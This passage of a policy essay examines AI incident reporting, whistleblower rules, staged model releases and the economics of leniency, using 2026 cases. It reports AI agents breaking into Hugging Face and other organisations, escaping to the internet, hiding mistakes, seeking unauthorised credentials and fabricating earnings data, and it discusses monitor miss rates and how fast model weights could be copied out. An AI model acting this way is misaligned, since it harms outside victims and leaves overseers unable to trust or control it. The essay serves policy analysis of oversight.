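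Even that may not help the engineer, because if SB 53 doesn't require the company to report the login, keeping quiet about it is not a violation. The engineer would have to show that the company broke some other rule, such as its own safety framework. The narrow definition of an incident weakens both the duty to report and the protection for whistleblowers.

New York's final law has no whistleblower protection of its own, although earlier drafts did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Victims also cannot sue under the law, so enforcement depends on the state's attorney general, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the Act, but they face the same uncertainty about which incidents a company has to report.

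States could fix this without deciding every hard case in advance. They could protect anyone at a developer, including contractors, who in good faith tells the regulator that a model gained access it should not have had, whether or not the law required the company to report it. An engineer could then report the login without first hiring a lawyer. Some of these reports would be trivial, but a regulator could read them in a few hours.

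## Limited releases and self-reported failures at AI developers in 2026

Incident laws apply after something has gone wrong. Before that, developers largely decide who may use a new model, and they usually release it to a few people first. This limited release is the nearest thing frontier AI has to a policy pilot. In 2026 developers also publicly disclosed a series of failures that no law clearly required them to report, and OpenAI twice halted some of its training.

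### From the laboratory to the public

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is the fullest public account of the steps. OpenAI has three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to outsiders. The release can come in two parts. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI offers some advanced capabilities in cybersecurity and the life sciences only to vetted specialists.

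| Stage | Who uses the model | What the developer can learn | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research** | Researchers, in an isolated environment | What the model attempts before its safety training is complete | How it behaves in ordinary work |
| **Staff use** | Employees, on the company's own systems | Mistakes in real work, with real permissions | Deliberate misuse |
| **Selected customers** | Vetted outsiders | Problems in other organisations' systems | Misuse by people who would fail the vetting |
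| **General release** | Almost anyone | Rare failures and actual misuse | Failures that leave no trace in its records |

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model to behave, so it relies on isolating and monitoring it. Researchers may also run a model on a much larger scale than a typical customer would. For one famous mathematics problem, they used 10,000 agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own. Once employees start using the model for their jobs, it can access the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI then has to rely much more on the model's training, automatic filters and monitoring.

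Staff use gives good evidence about ordinary mistakes, and earlier in 2026 it exposed failures that tests had missed in an OpenAI model. It gives little evidence about malicious users. If one person in 100,000 would try to use a model to attack a hospital's computers, a group of 5,000 employees has about a 95% chance of containing no such person. Vetting is meant to keep such people out of the next group too, but if 100 million people then get access, about 1,000 of them would try. A developer can pay experts to act as attackers before release, as OpenAI does, but the experts may not think of everything that 1,000 real attackers would.

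At OpenAI, a model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI says it held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards, so the standards seem to delay some releases. But OpenAI runs the reviews itself. An internal safety group may check the decisions, and a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, oversees them. OpenAI's position is much like that of a Chinese mayor who wants a promotion and reports on the city's own trial, except that OpenAI also decides on the rollout.

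Outsiders may soon see more of OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI on 16 November, names four groups that will examine them from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangement has rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors will be most useful if they can publish a bad finding even when OpenAI objects.

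### The break-in at Hugging Face

Staged release makes sense if a model becomes more dangerous as more people use it, but the most serious known failure of 2026 happened during research and mainly involved a model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

The July break-in at Hugging Face began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. Nobody had told the models to attack the company, according to OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

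The state also says that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. There had been at least one sign inside the company when an internal service that the models were misusing broke down on 4 July. Staff began treating the breakdown as a security incident the next day, but they may not have realised at first that models were responsible or that anyone outside OpenAI had been affected.

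The break-in was public knowledge by late July. On 26 August OpenAI published a detailed report in which it called the break-in a "warning shot". The security company CrowdStrike had advised on the investigation, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own reports. Other developers had three accounts to learn from within two months, far more than Baidu's rivals got after the Wuhan outage.

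### The August pause

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. It had stopped two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on a model it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold, as did many research projects involving cybersecurity or its next model, Astra, until they could meet a tougher security standard (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Smaller training runs and work on existing products continued.

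The break-in was only part of the reason. Earlier in August, OpenAI had told Axios that it was pausing some work because of Astra's hacking ability. After more tests, the company concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, explained that Astra was the first model to reach "Critical", the top level in the company's own safety rules. This supports releasing models in stages, since OpenAI found out before customers had the model.

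OpenAI said the new safeguards had come at "great cost". Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). The lost time may have cost more, because not all competitors stopped. On 14 August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but in February it had softened an earlier commitment to pause (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

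### Six older incidents and a new rule

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. Its models hid mistakes, looked for login credentials they had no permission to use, put files on public websites and communicated between environments that were supposed to be separate. One model made up earnings data when it could not find the real figures. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) lists all six.

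Any OpenAI employee can now propose an incident for disclosure. The company aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complicated cases, especially those that involve other organisations, will take longer and have no fixed deadline. This exception is understandable, because an affected organisation may need time to repair its systems, but it also covers the incidents that outsiders most need to know about. If employees disagree about whether to publish, the internal safety group decides, and an employee whose proposal is rejected can appeal to senior leaders.

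The rule is more useful than most of the incident laws in one respect, because OpenAI promises to investigate failures whether or not they hurt anyone, and to disclose them where possible and appropriate. But the promise is voluntary, and OpenAI can withdraw it. The company would pay no fine for missing its own deadline unless a court decided that it had misled the public.

### The September pause

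The new rule had its first test within days. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to have no live internet connection reached the internet and asked another company's chatbot questions. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and a person started investigating 3 minutes later. OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and most other use of tools by its most capable models until 1 October. The incident was public by 27 September, when the IANS news agency reported on OpenAI's account in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This was within the six business days, counted from the incident itself.

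According to OpenAI, its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any successful attempt. Only the second assumption was correct. Because OpenAI had written both down, it knew which part of its argument had failed and had a clear reason to stop. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that developers should have to produce a safety case before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

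After the two failures, OpenAI added two independent barriers, and its strongest models now keep trying to break out so that staff can find weaknesses first. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company also said in October that it would no longer allow frontier models on the internet during training. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

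Most of the two and a half hours in September probably went on working out what had happened and what to do, so a faster switch would have saved little time. The more important change is that OpenAI's system now pauses work automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. An agent that takes one action every 10 seconds can take 900 in two and a half hours, but only about four in 35 seconds.

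The September incident suggests that monitoring had improved, since in July OpenAI needed the victim to tell it. But OpenAI can't tell from one detected escape how many others the monitors missed. It could estimate this by having a separate team stage 100 escapes without warning the people who run the monitors. If the monitors caught 90, OpenAI could estimate that they miss about 10% of real escapes, at least of the kinds the team had thought of.

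### Anthropic, Meta and the British tests

Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, but only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The timing suggests that Anthropic checked its records because of OpenAI's news, much as airlines are supposed to learn from each other's near misses. It also suggests that Anthropic had not noticed the break-ins when they happened.

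In early August Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked another organisation's system. Meta blamed an outside testing company, which had set up the test incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by the office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

Britain's AI Security Institute also found 19 instances in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted attacks, according to a report linked in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, a short analysis of the August pause. The institute is a government body with no product to sell, so its findings are a useful check on what developers choose to say.

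Many security experts thought basic precautions would have prevented many of the incidents, according to Fried and Sabin. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told them that the company had lacked some controls and that its models had improved faster than it expected. Only the unexpected speed of improvement would be much of an excuse under a rule that forgives honest mistakes.

### Washington's voluntary scheme

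The US government had meanwhile begun to decide who could use new models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to Al Habtoor Research Centre. Compliance was formally voluntary, and the order explicitly created no licensing requirement. Lawyers at Just Security argued that the president could not have created one without existing legal authority or a new law from Congress.

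Ten days later the government used a different power, placing export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw both models, and they returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare.

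On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of government-vetted organisations. It said this should not become the long-term norm (RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026)). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a think tank essay published the same day, concluded that the voluntary scheme was really a system of compulsory approval.

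A limited release of GPT-5.6 could have made a good pilot because it had a few known users and a government that wanted to know what happened. But nobody announced what the trial was meant to find out or which results would allow a wider release. The administration reportedly finished a framework for the scheme in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a former government technology adviser, calling the approvals "almost vibes-based." Like Chinese robotaxi companies during the permit freeze after Wuhan, developers could not know what they had to prove.

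Access before release would also not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The main model involved had no release date, so the 30-day period would never have begun. A government that wants to catch such failures also has to look at how models are used in research and by staff.

### What candour cost

Anthropic says it had tested its model with government officials and received assurances that the model was safe. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes most regulation, says the government then imposed the export controls on the basis of verbal evidence, with no report of an expert evaluation. Officials may have had good reasons that they could not publish, but other developers saw that a company could cooperate with the government and still lose its best product without warning.

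That loss is far larger than the discount on fines in a typical safe harbour. If a withdrawn model had been earning $20 million a day, its developer would have lost $380 million over the 19 days between 12 June and 1 July. An 80% discount on the maximum fine under California's incident law would save the developer $800,000.

Suppose the developer then discovers that an unreleased model has broken into a small company. If it reports this, it expects a 5% chance of a similar withdrawal, for an average loss of $19 million. If it says nothing, there is a 10% chance that someone finds out and a 40% chance that the government then withdraws its product, for an average loss of $15.2 million, so silence is slightly cheaper. If the government promised not to withdraw a released product merely because of a fault that the developer had reported and fixed, and this cut the 5% to 1%, reporting would cost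 only $3.8 million on average. The promise would need an exception for emergencies, but the government could publish what counts as one.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for misleading and endangering the public. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times and that the company supplied this figure itself, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). Cautious lawyers at other developers might conclude from the lawsuit that counting such failures is a legal risk.

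But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of saying too little. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state demanded records of the incidents and says the company answered mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If the court agrees, developers may learn from the penalty, as from Cruise's fines, that partial disclosure is expensive. The state's other main claim is that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. Developers could reasonably be held liable for that, however candid they were afterwards. The court has not yet ruled on either claim.

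Investors can also discourage candour. Some Anthropic investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about the dangers of AI, according to reporting cited by Axios, although another investor thought the company's warnings were credible.

### Who could have found out

A voluntary report's value depends partly on whether anyone else would have discovered the failure. Hugging Face already knew about the attack on its systems, so OpenAI could have delayed the news but probably could not have suppressed it. Some of the other incidents left almost no evidence for outsiders to find.

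| Incident | Who could have detected it if the developer had stayed silent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which did |
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | The three organisations, if they noticed and could trace the intruder |
| A Meta model hacks another organisation | The victim, and the testing company that set up the test |
| OpenAI's models put files on public websites | The websites' owners, though an upload would look ordinary to them |
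| OpenAI's models hide mistakes during training | Only employees, or an inspector with access to the records |
| An OpenAI model questions an outside chatbot in September | The chatbot's owner, in theory |

Victims are also less likely to expose a developer than it might seem. The owner of a small website may discover a break-in without ever learning that an AI model was responsible, or whose model it was. Most victims are less able to investigate an attack than Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security staff.

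### Volunteers or selected stories

Developers' conduct in 2026 can be read as evidence that they will report failures without a promise of immunity. OpenAI disclosed several incidents that outsiders were unlikely to discover, including some that made its models look dishonest and its controls look weak. It also stopped valuable work twice and publicly explained why. Chen said the company was making these disclosures voluntarily because the industry had no common standard for disclosure and needed to share what it was learning. Anthropic and Meta also reported break-ins.

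Alternatively, the public may have heard only what developers chose to disclose. *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (Focal News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's public log listed 28 incidents when California sued, while the state alleged at least 80. If both counts use the same definition, the log covered at most 35% of the incidents the state alleged. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, said that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and called for mandatory ones, with powers to investigate.

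The timing also supports this second reading. OpenAI disclosed its October incident 11 months later, after the attack on Hugging Face had already drawn scrutiny from journalists, foreign regulators and state investigators. By then, each new admission did less damage to its reputation, and keeping an incident secret had become riskier. A developer with no public scandal might behave differently.

Some critics suspect a commercial motive, and Constellation Research ran a headline questioning whether Anthropic's report about the three victims was a real worry or marketing. News that a model can break into real companies does advertise its abilities. But a commercial motive can't explain why OpenAI admitted that a model had invented earnings figures, because customers don't want a model that does that.

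Both readings are partly right. The September disclosures show that, when public attention is high, at least one developer will report embarrassing failures without immunity, even ones that outsiders could not have found. The gap between 28 and 80 shows that such reports are a poor measure of how many failures occur. It doesn't show that OpenAI hid the worst ones, because the unpublished incidents may be minor or still under investigation, or the victims may have asked for time. But the state says the victims of OpenAI's agents include a law enforcement agency, a federal agency and schools, and some of them may not know what happened.

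Someone with access to all the records could check whether OpenAI tended to publish the milder incidents by comparing the published ones with the rest. Suppose that 10 of the 28 published incidents (36%) reached another organisation's systems, compared with 30 of the other 52 (58%). OpenAI would then have tended to publish the milder cases. If the published incidents had the higher share instead, the public log would be incomplete but not misleading about the worst dangers. California could make this comparison if OpenAI hands over the records the state has demanded, and METR or another embedded assessor could make it sooner.

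## When leniency brings reports and when it brings risk: the cases compared

In 2026 OpenAI published failures that outsiders would probably never have found, while the mining company in Daixian hid deaths for years. Character may explain part of the difference, but so may the losses each company expected. A simple model of those losses helps show when leniency will bring reports and when it will mainly make companies less careful.

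### The decision to report

Suppose a company discovers a failure that nobody outside knows about. If it reports the failure, it pays a penalty, *f*, plus the other costs of reporting, *k*, such as bad publicity, lawsuits and lost permits. If it stays silent, there is a chance, *p*, that somebody finds out. The company then pays *F*, which covers the fine for hiding the failure and any publicity and lawsuits that follow. A company that cares only about its average costs will report if:

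*f + k < pF*

For example, let *p* be 0.2, *F* $10 million and *k* $1 million. Silence costs the company $2 million on average (0.2 × $10 million). Reporting costs $1 million plus the penalty, so the company reports if the penalty is below $1 million. The regulator can therefore charge a $900,000 penalty and still get the report.

Now suppose *F* is only $1 million, California's maximum fine for a missed report. Silence costs $200,000 on average (*pF*), while reporting costs $1 million (*k*) even if the regulator waives the whole penalty, so full immunity fails. More inspections alone would not be enough, because even certain discovery would only make silence as expensive as reporting. The regulator would also have to raise *F* or lower *k*.

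Part of *k* comes from the company's own paperwork. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, warns that companies bury the findings of their investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trade secrets also add to *k*. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests the EU's aviation rules as a model. These rules require reports of some events, invite reports of others, remove names, and avoid punishing honest mistakes. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models in use, cites a proposal to go further and have independent bodies investigate, separately from decisions about liability.

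But some of *k* is worth keeping, because lawsuits compensate victims. Raising the chance of discovery avoids this problem. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) recommends paying whistleblowers a share of the resulting penalty, perhaps the 10–30% that two American financial regulators pay. Money played some part in 27% of its cases, even though rewards were rarely available. At those rates, a $1 million fine would produce a reward of $100,000 to $300,000, which may not persuade a well-paid AI engineer to risk a career. A larger *F* would make silence more expensive and fund a larger reward.

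According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, reporting systems may work better for risks that the people reporting them want others to know about. If a developer finds a fault in a tool that all its rivals use, reporting it does the developer little harm and may get the tool fixed. A developer that has lost control of its own model needs a stronger incentive to report it.

### Care before the failure

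Leniency also changes how much a company spends on preventing failures. In the first example, a failure costs the company $2 million on average if it stays silent. Under full immunity, the company reports the failure and pays only *k*, which halves the cost to $1 million.

Suppose a safety test costs $150,000 and makes a failure 10 percentage points less likely. If a failure costs the company $2 million, including a $1 million penalty, the test saves $200,000 on average, so the company runs it. Full immunity removes the penalty, so the test saves only $100,000 and the company skips it. If the penalty is instead reduced to $900,000, the test saves $190,000 and the company still runs it. The regulator gets the same report as it would under full immunity.

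*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) proves a general version of this result. In its model, reporting has no costs apart from the penalty, so offenders report if that penalty is no higher than *p* times the penalty for being caught after staying silent. If the authority sets the two equal, people have as much reason as before to avoid causing harm, and the authority saves money because it no longer has to examine those who confess. Risk-averse companies also benefit because they pay a known amount instead of risking a larger penalty.

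The saving in inspections can be small. Suppose there are 1,000 companies, 100 of which have had a failure, and the authority inspects 20% of those that report nothing. Without a discount, nobody reports, so the authority carries out 200 inspections. With the right discount, the 100 companies that had a failure report it, and the authority inspects 180 of the other 900, only 20 fewer than before.

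For frontier AI, the more important gain is that other companies can learn from five times as many failures, since the reports cover all 100 and the 200 inspections would have found about 20. Kaplow and Shavell's model does not include this gain.

The regulator cannot stop inspecting once reports arrive. If it halved the inspection rate in the first example, *p* would fall to 0.1 and silence would cost only $1 million, no more than *k*. Even a penalty of zero for companies that report would not make reporting cheaper than silence. Kaplow and Shavell also found that the best inspection rate is never zero. Because a company may misjudge *p*, the regulator should announce how many inspections it will carry out.

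### Faults nobody has looked for

In both models, the company already knows about its failure, but an AI developer may have to search millions of records to find one, and it may prefer not to know.

Suppose a search costs $300,000 and has a 50% chance of finding a failure, and reporting a failure costs the company $1.9 million in total. Searching then costs $1.25 million on average. If the company doesn't search, there is still a 50% chance that a failure exists. If one does, there is a 20% chance that someone else finds it and the company pays $10 million. Not searching therefore costs $1 million on average, which is $250,000 less than searching.

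The regulator could make searching worthwhile by cutting the penalty for a reported failure from $900,000 to below $400,000, but the company would then have less reason to prevent failures. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, propose making fines depend on how hard a company looked for its own faults. In the example, the regulator could keep the $900,000 penalty but raise the fine from $10 million to $14 million when someone else finds a failure at a company that never searched. Not searching would then cost $1.4 million on average, more than searching.

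The regulator would have to judge whether a company had searched seriously, which is difficult because even a willing company can miss incidents. Anthropic's first scan of its models' records missed one of four, according to *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI failures that draws on criminology.

American environmental law provides some evidence on how lenient regulators should be. From the 1990s, many states rewarded companies for checking their own pollution. Some offered "privilege", which keeps a company's internal audit from being used as evidence against it. Others offered complete immunity, which waives all penalties for violations that a company reports. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) compared toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states between 1989 and 2003. It estimated that privilege reduced emissions by about 8–16%,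 depending on the statistical model, while complete immunity raised them by about 5–12%.

These results fit the prediction that some protection encourages companies to look for faults, while too much makes them careless. But 20 of the 22 states with immunity also had privilege. Adding the two estimates suggests that emissions in states with both were about 4% lower than in states with neither. The study is therefore evidence that privilege works better without immunity, but not that packages containing immunity increase pollution.

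The first version of the study also credited limited penalty reductions with lowering emissions. The summary of the published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes, 2013), mentions only privilege and sweeping immunity, so the evidence for modest discounts is probably weaker. The companies also reported their own emissions, so some of the changes may reflect better or worse counting.

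Another study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance, while regulators moved inspections away from them. This is encouraging, but companies that volunteer may already have been better run than others. Reducing inspections of an AI developer on the same grounds would be risky, because a developer could earn trust by reporting minor faults and then hide a serious one.

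### Losses larger than the company

No fine or lawsuit can take more than a company owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a company therefore treats a loss larger than its assets as equal to them. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear power plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage. The company may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on safety.

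Suppose an AI developer has $50 billion in assets and runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The average annual harm is $1 billion, but the developer's average annual liability is at most $50 million. A precaution that halves the risk is worth $500 million a year to society but at most $25 million to the developer. If it costs $200 million a year, the developer has no financial reason to take it. Doubling the fine for a disaster would not change this, because the developer would already lose all its assets.

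A court that asks whether the company was careful can partly solve this problem. Suppose a company with $3 billion could cause $10 billion of harm, and a $40 million precaution would reduce the chance from 2% to 1%. If the company has to pay for any accident, the precaution reduces its expected liability by only $30 million, so it skips the precaution. If it has to pay only when it was careless, the precaution removes its whole expected liability of $60 million, so it takes the precaution. Fault liability has this advantage only for precautions that a court already expects.

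Governments could require AI developers to buy insurance, though no insurer could pay for a $1 trillion disaster. In a later paper, *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell found that such requirements tend to make companies more careful if insurers can see what precautions they take, and less careful if insurers cannot. An insurer can check whether a developer has installed a monitor, but would find it much harder to tell whether engineers take the monitor's warnings seriously.

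Kaplow and Shavell assume that the largest possible penalty is at least as great as the harm. Without that assumption, the best policy may be to examine everyone. This would be impractical for a tax authority, but only a few companies build frontier models, so a regulator could put inspectors in all of them.

### The nine cases side by side

The table describes the nine cases in the model's terms. The detection entries are rough judgements, because nobody knows how many failures stayed hidden.

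| Case | Chance of discovering a hidden failure | What the authorities forgave | Limit on harm | Ability to stop | Who learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **National policy pilots** | Moderate; local officials helped produce the results | No formal waiver; failed pilots usually lapsed quietly | About 19 sites on average | Good for most policies | Central ministries, often from flattering results |
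| **Rules for officials** | Low for procedural shortcuts | Honest mistakes and some deliberate breaches | None in the rules | Depends on the project | Mainly the committee that judged the case |
| **Workplace accidents** | High for large accidents, lower for single deaths | Nothing after a serious accident | Usually one site | Good, if inspectors know of the danger | Investigators, once someone exposed the accident |
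| **P2P lending** | Low until the money ran out | Illegal deposit-taking, through weak enforcement | None for a platform as a whole | Poor once lending had grown | Everyone, after savers had lost their money |
| **Robotaxis in Wuhan** | Very high for the outage, low for its cause | Permits returned without a public explanation | Permitted cars and areas | Good | Baidu and probably its regulators |
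| **AI sandboxes** | From low in Guangzhou to high in Yizhuang | First offences, or fines during an agreed trial | Clear in Yizhuang, unclear in Guangzhou | Good for supervised applications | Supervisors; in the EU, also the public in summary |
| **American aviation reports** | Fairly high where radar records the error | Penalties for inadvertent errors without an accident | Usually one or two aircraft | Good | The whole industry |
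| **AI incident laws** | Low for failures inside a developer | Nothing in California or New York; China may reduce penalties | None in the reporting duty | Depends on other laws | Regulators, if the incident meets the definition |
| **Limited releases in 2026** | High for an attack on an expert victim, low for internal failures | No promise of leniency | The number of users, while the weights stay inside | Good for a model the developer still controls | Everyone, for the incidents developers published |

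P2P platforms stayed silent even though the formal penalty for admitting losses was often close to zero, because the risk of a run made *k* enormous. Under the one-vote veto, the main problem was *f*, since officials lost their promotion even if they reported the accident. Suppose that losing the promotion counts as 10, a discovered cover-up counts as 15, and reporting has no other drawbacks. The official will report only if the chance of discovery is above two-thirds. That threshold rises with the penalty for the accident and falls with the penalty for the cover-up.

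Aircrew had the best terms for reporting, with a low *f*, a low *k* and a fairly high *p*. Their waiver excludes accidents, which makes sense because nobody can hide a crash, but the same exclusion would work badly for AI. If a developer lost control of a model inside its own computers, it could easily hide the failure, and other developers would urgently need to know about it, yet the developer would get the least protection for reporting it. A large reduction in the penalty, short of full immunity, would suit such cases better.

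Encouraging risk-taking may do some good when officials are overcautious, but P2P platforms and AI developers did not need the encouragement. Forgiving a failure is much less dangerous if the same activity cannot grow until someone has understood what went wrong. China could enforce such a pause through its robotaxi permits but not through its P2P rules.

Lessons spread most widely in aviation, where NASA shares them with the whole industry. A government that reduces a penalty to get information and then keeps the information to itself loses as much deterrence as one that shares it, for a much smaller benefit.

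P2P lending combined great tolerance with almost no disclosure, which counts against the idea that more forgiveness always brings more reports. These comparisons can't prove the model, however, because the cases differ in many other ways.

### Trials that nobody can undo

The most serious objection to piloting frontier AI is that a pilot needs a boundary, and some failures of AI have none.

The problem is clearest for open-weight models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back. The framework is by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They point out that once the weights are public, the developer can't see who uses the model or for what. Users can also remove its safeguards. Researchers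 defeated some of the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge by training it further on as few as ten unrelated examples. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model by what a well-resourced group could make it do, not by how it behaves at release.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models how much it matters whether society can reverse a release. The model assumes that people discover harm only by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

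Suppose a technology brings $1 billion a year in benefits but has a 15% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does $10 billion of damage a year. A full release reveals within a year whether it is harmful. In that year society loses $500 million on average ($1 billion minus 15% of $10 billion). If society can then withdraw a harmful technology, it gains an average of $850 million in the second year, so the release is worthwhile. If it cannot, it loses another $500 million on average in the second year, and the best choice in Gans's model is not to release the technology.

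If the chance of harm were 10%, the best irreversible release would be at half scale. It would gain an average of $225 million over the two years, compared with $900 million for a full release that society could reverse. So the usual argument for piloting, that people learn by using a technology, is much weaker when they cannot act on what they learn.

This example also assumes that a year of full use would reveal any harm, which is unlikely for rare disasters. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), another economic model, notes that when harms are rare and extreme, people grow more optimistic the longer they go without a disaster. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that it has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each month. After two years without one, the regulator should lower that 10% estimate only to about 8%, but executives and ministers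 may well lower theirs much further.

The lessons from many small failures may also be worth less than one disaster costs. Suppose a year's trial would produce lessons worth $2 billion but carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The expected loss is $5 billion, so the trial should not go ahead. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be $50 million and the trial would be well worth running. The decision therefore depends on the probability of disaster, which the trial is far too small to measure.

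### What staged access and early stopping can limit

Supporters of pilots can reply that a regulator doesn't need to know this probability if it can limit the loss. Some trials allow this. If one of a few hundred vetted users finds a way to misuse a model that stays on the developer's computers, the developer can shut off access within minutes. That limits the damage to what the user did before the shutdown.

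Even open-weight developers can begin with restricted access. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access through an online service. Tse and colleagues recommend using this approach for models of intermediate risk and suspending the release of the most dangerous ones. Staged access gave Z.AI several chances to change its mind, but publishing the weights was irreversible, so the earlier tests had to be good enough to justify giving up control permanently. Because Z.AI also helped write the standard that it recommends, an outside body would be better placed to decide when a model is ready.

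Waiting a long time also delays benefits. Defenders can run open-weight models on their own computers to find and fix security flaws, and researchers can study them in ways that closed models don't allow. Tse and colleagues suggest comparing each release with models that are already available. If criminals can already download a model that is just as capable, another one adds little risk. But they acknowledge that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

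For models that stay under a developer's control, the regulator can limit how fast use grows. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a technology that cannot shrink once it has grown. People learn about its dangers partly through wider use and partly through waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, in this model, a cap on growth that changes with the evidence gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows. The company may always grow more slowly than the cap allows.

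The cap should depend on how long failures take to appear, a delay that proved costly in P2P lending. If failures take three months to appear and the number of users doubles every month, eight times as many people will be using the model by the time the first failure appears. If the number doubles every six months, only about 1.4 times as many will be using it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's result depends on a cap that the company cannot break. For frontier AI, this assumption may fail before a model has any customers, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A model that can copy its own weights to an outside computer can escape any limit on its release.

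Early stopping helps only if people can act before the damage becomes permanent. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, copying them over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about 13 minutes. OpenAI's monitors detected the September escape within 15 minutes, which could have been too late. Limiting outgoing traffic to 100 megabits a second would stretch the copy to about 22 hours. OpenAI now requires staff to pause any suspicious activity they cannot explain within 30 minutes, according to *Deviant Machines*. That would leave plenty of time to stop the copy on the slower connection, but the faster one would already have finished.

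Such measures can make some trials of frontier AI reasonably safe. They work best against failures that begin slowly and can continue only on the developer's computers. They offer little protection if one answer from a model is enough to help somebody build a weapon, because switching the model off does not erase what the person has learned.

### A rule for forgiving failures and starting trials

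A regulator should reduce the penalty for an honest failure if the developer reports it promptly, keeps the records, corrects the fault and lets the regulator warn others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on AI companies, describes a similar safe harbour for companies that look systematically for violations. The safe harbour would exclude certain serious or bad-faith cases.

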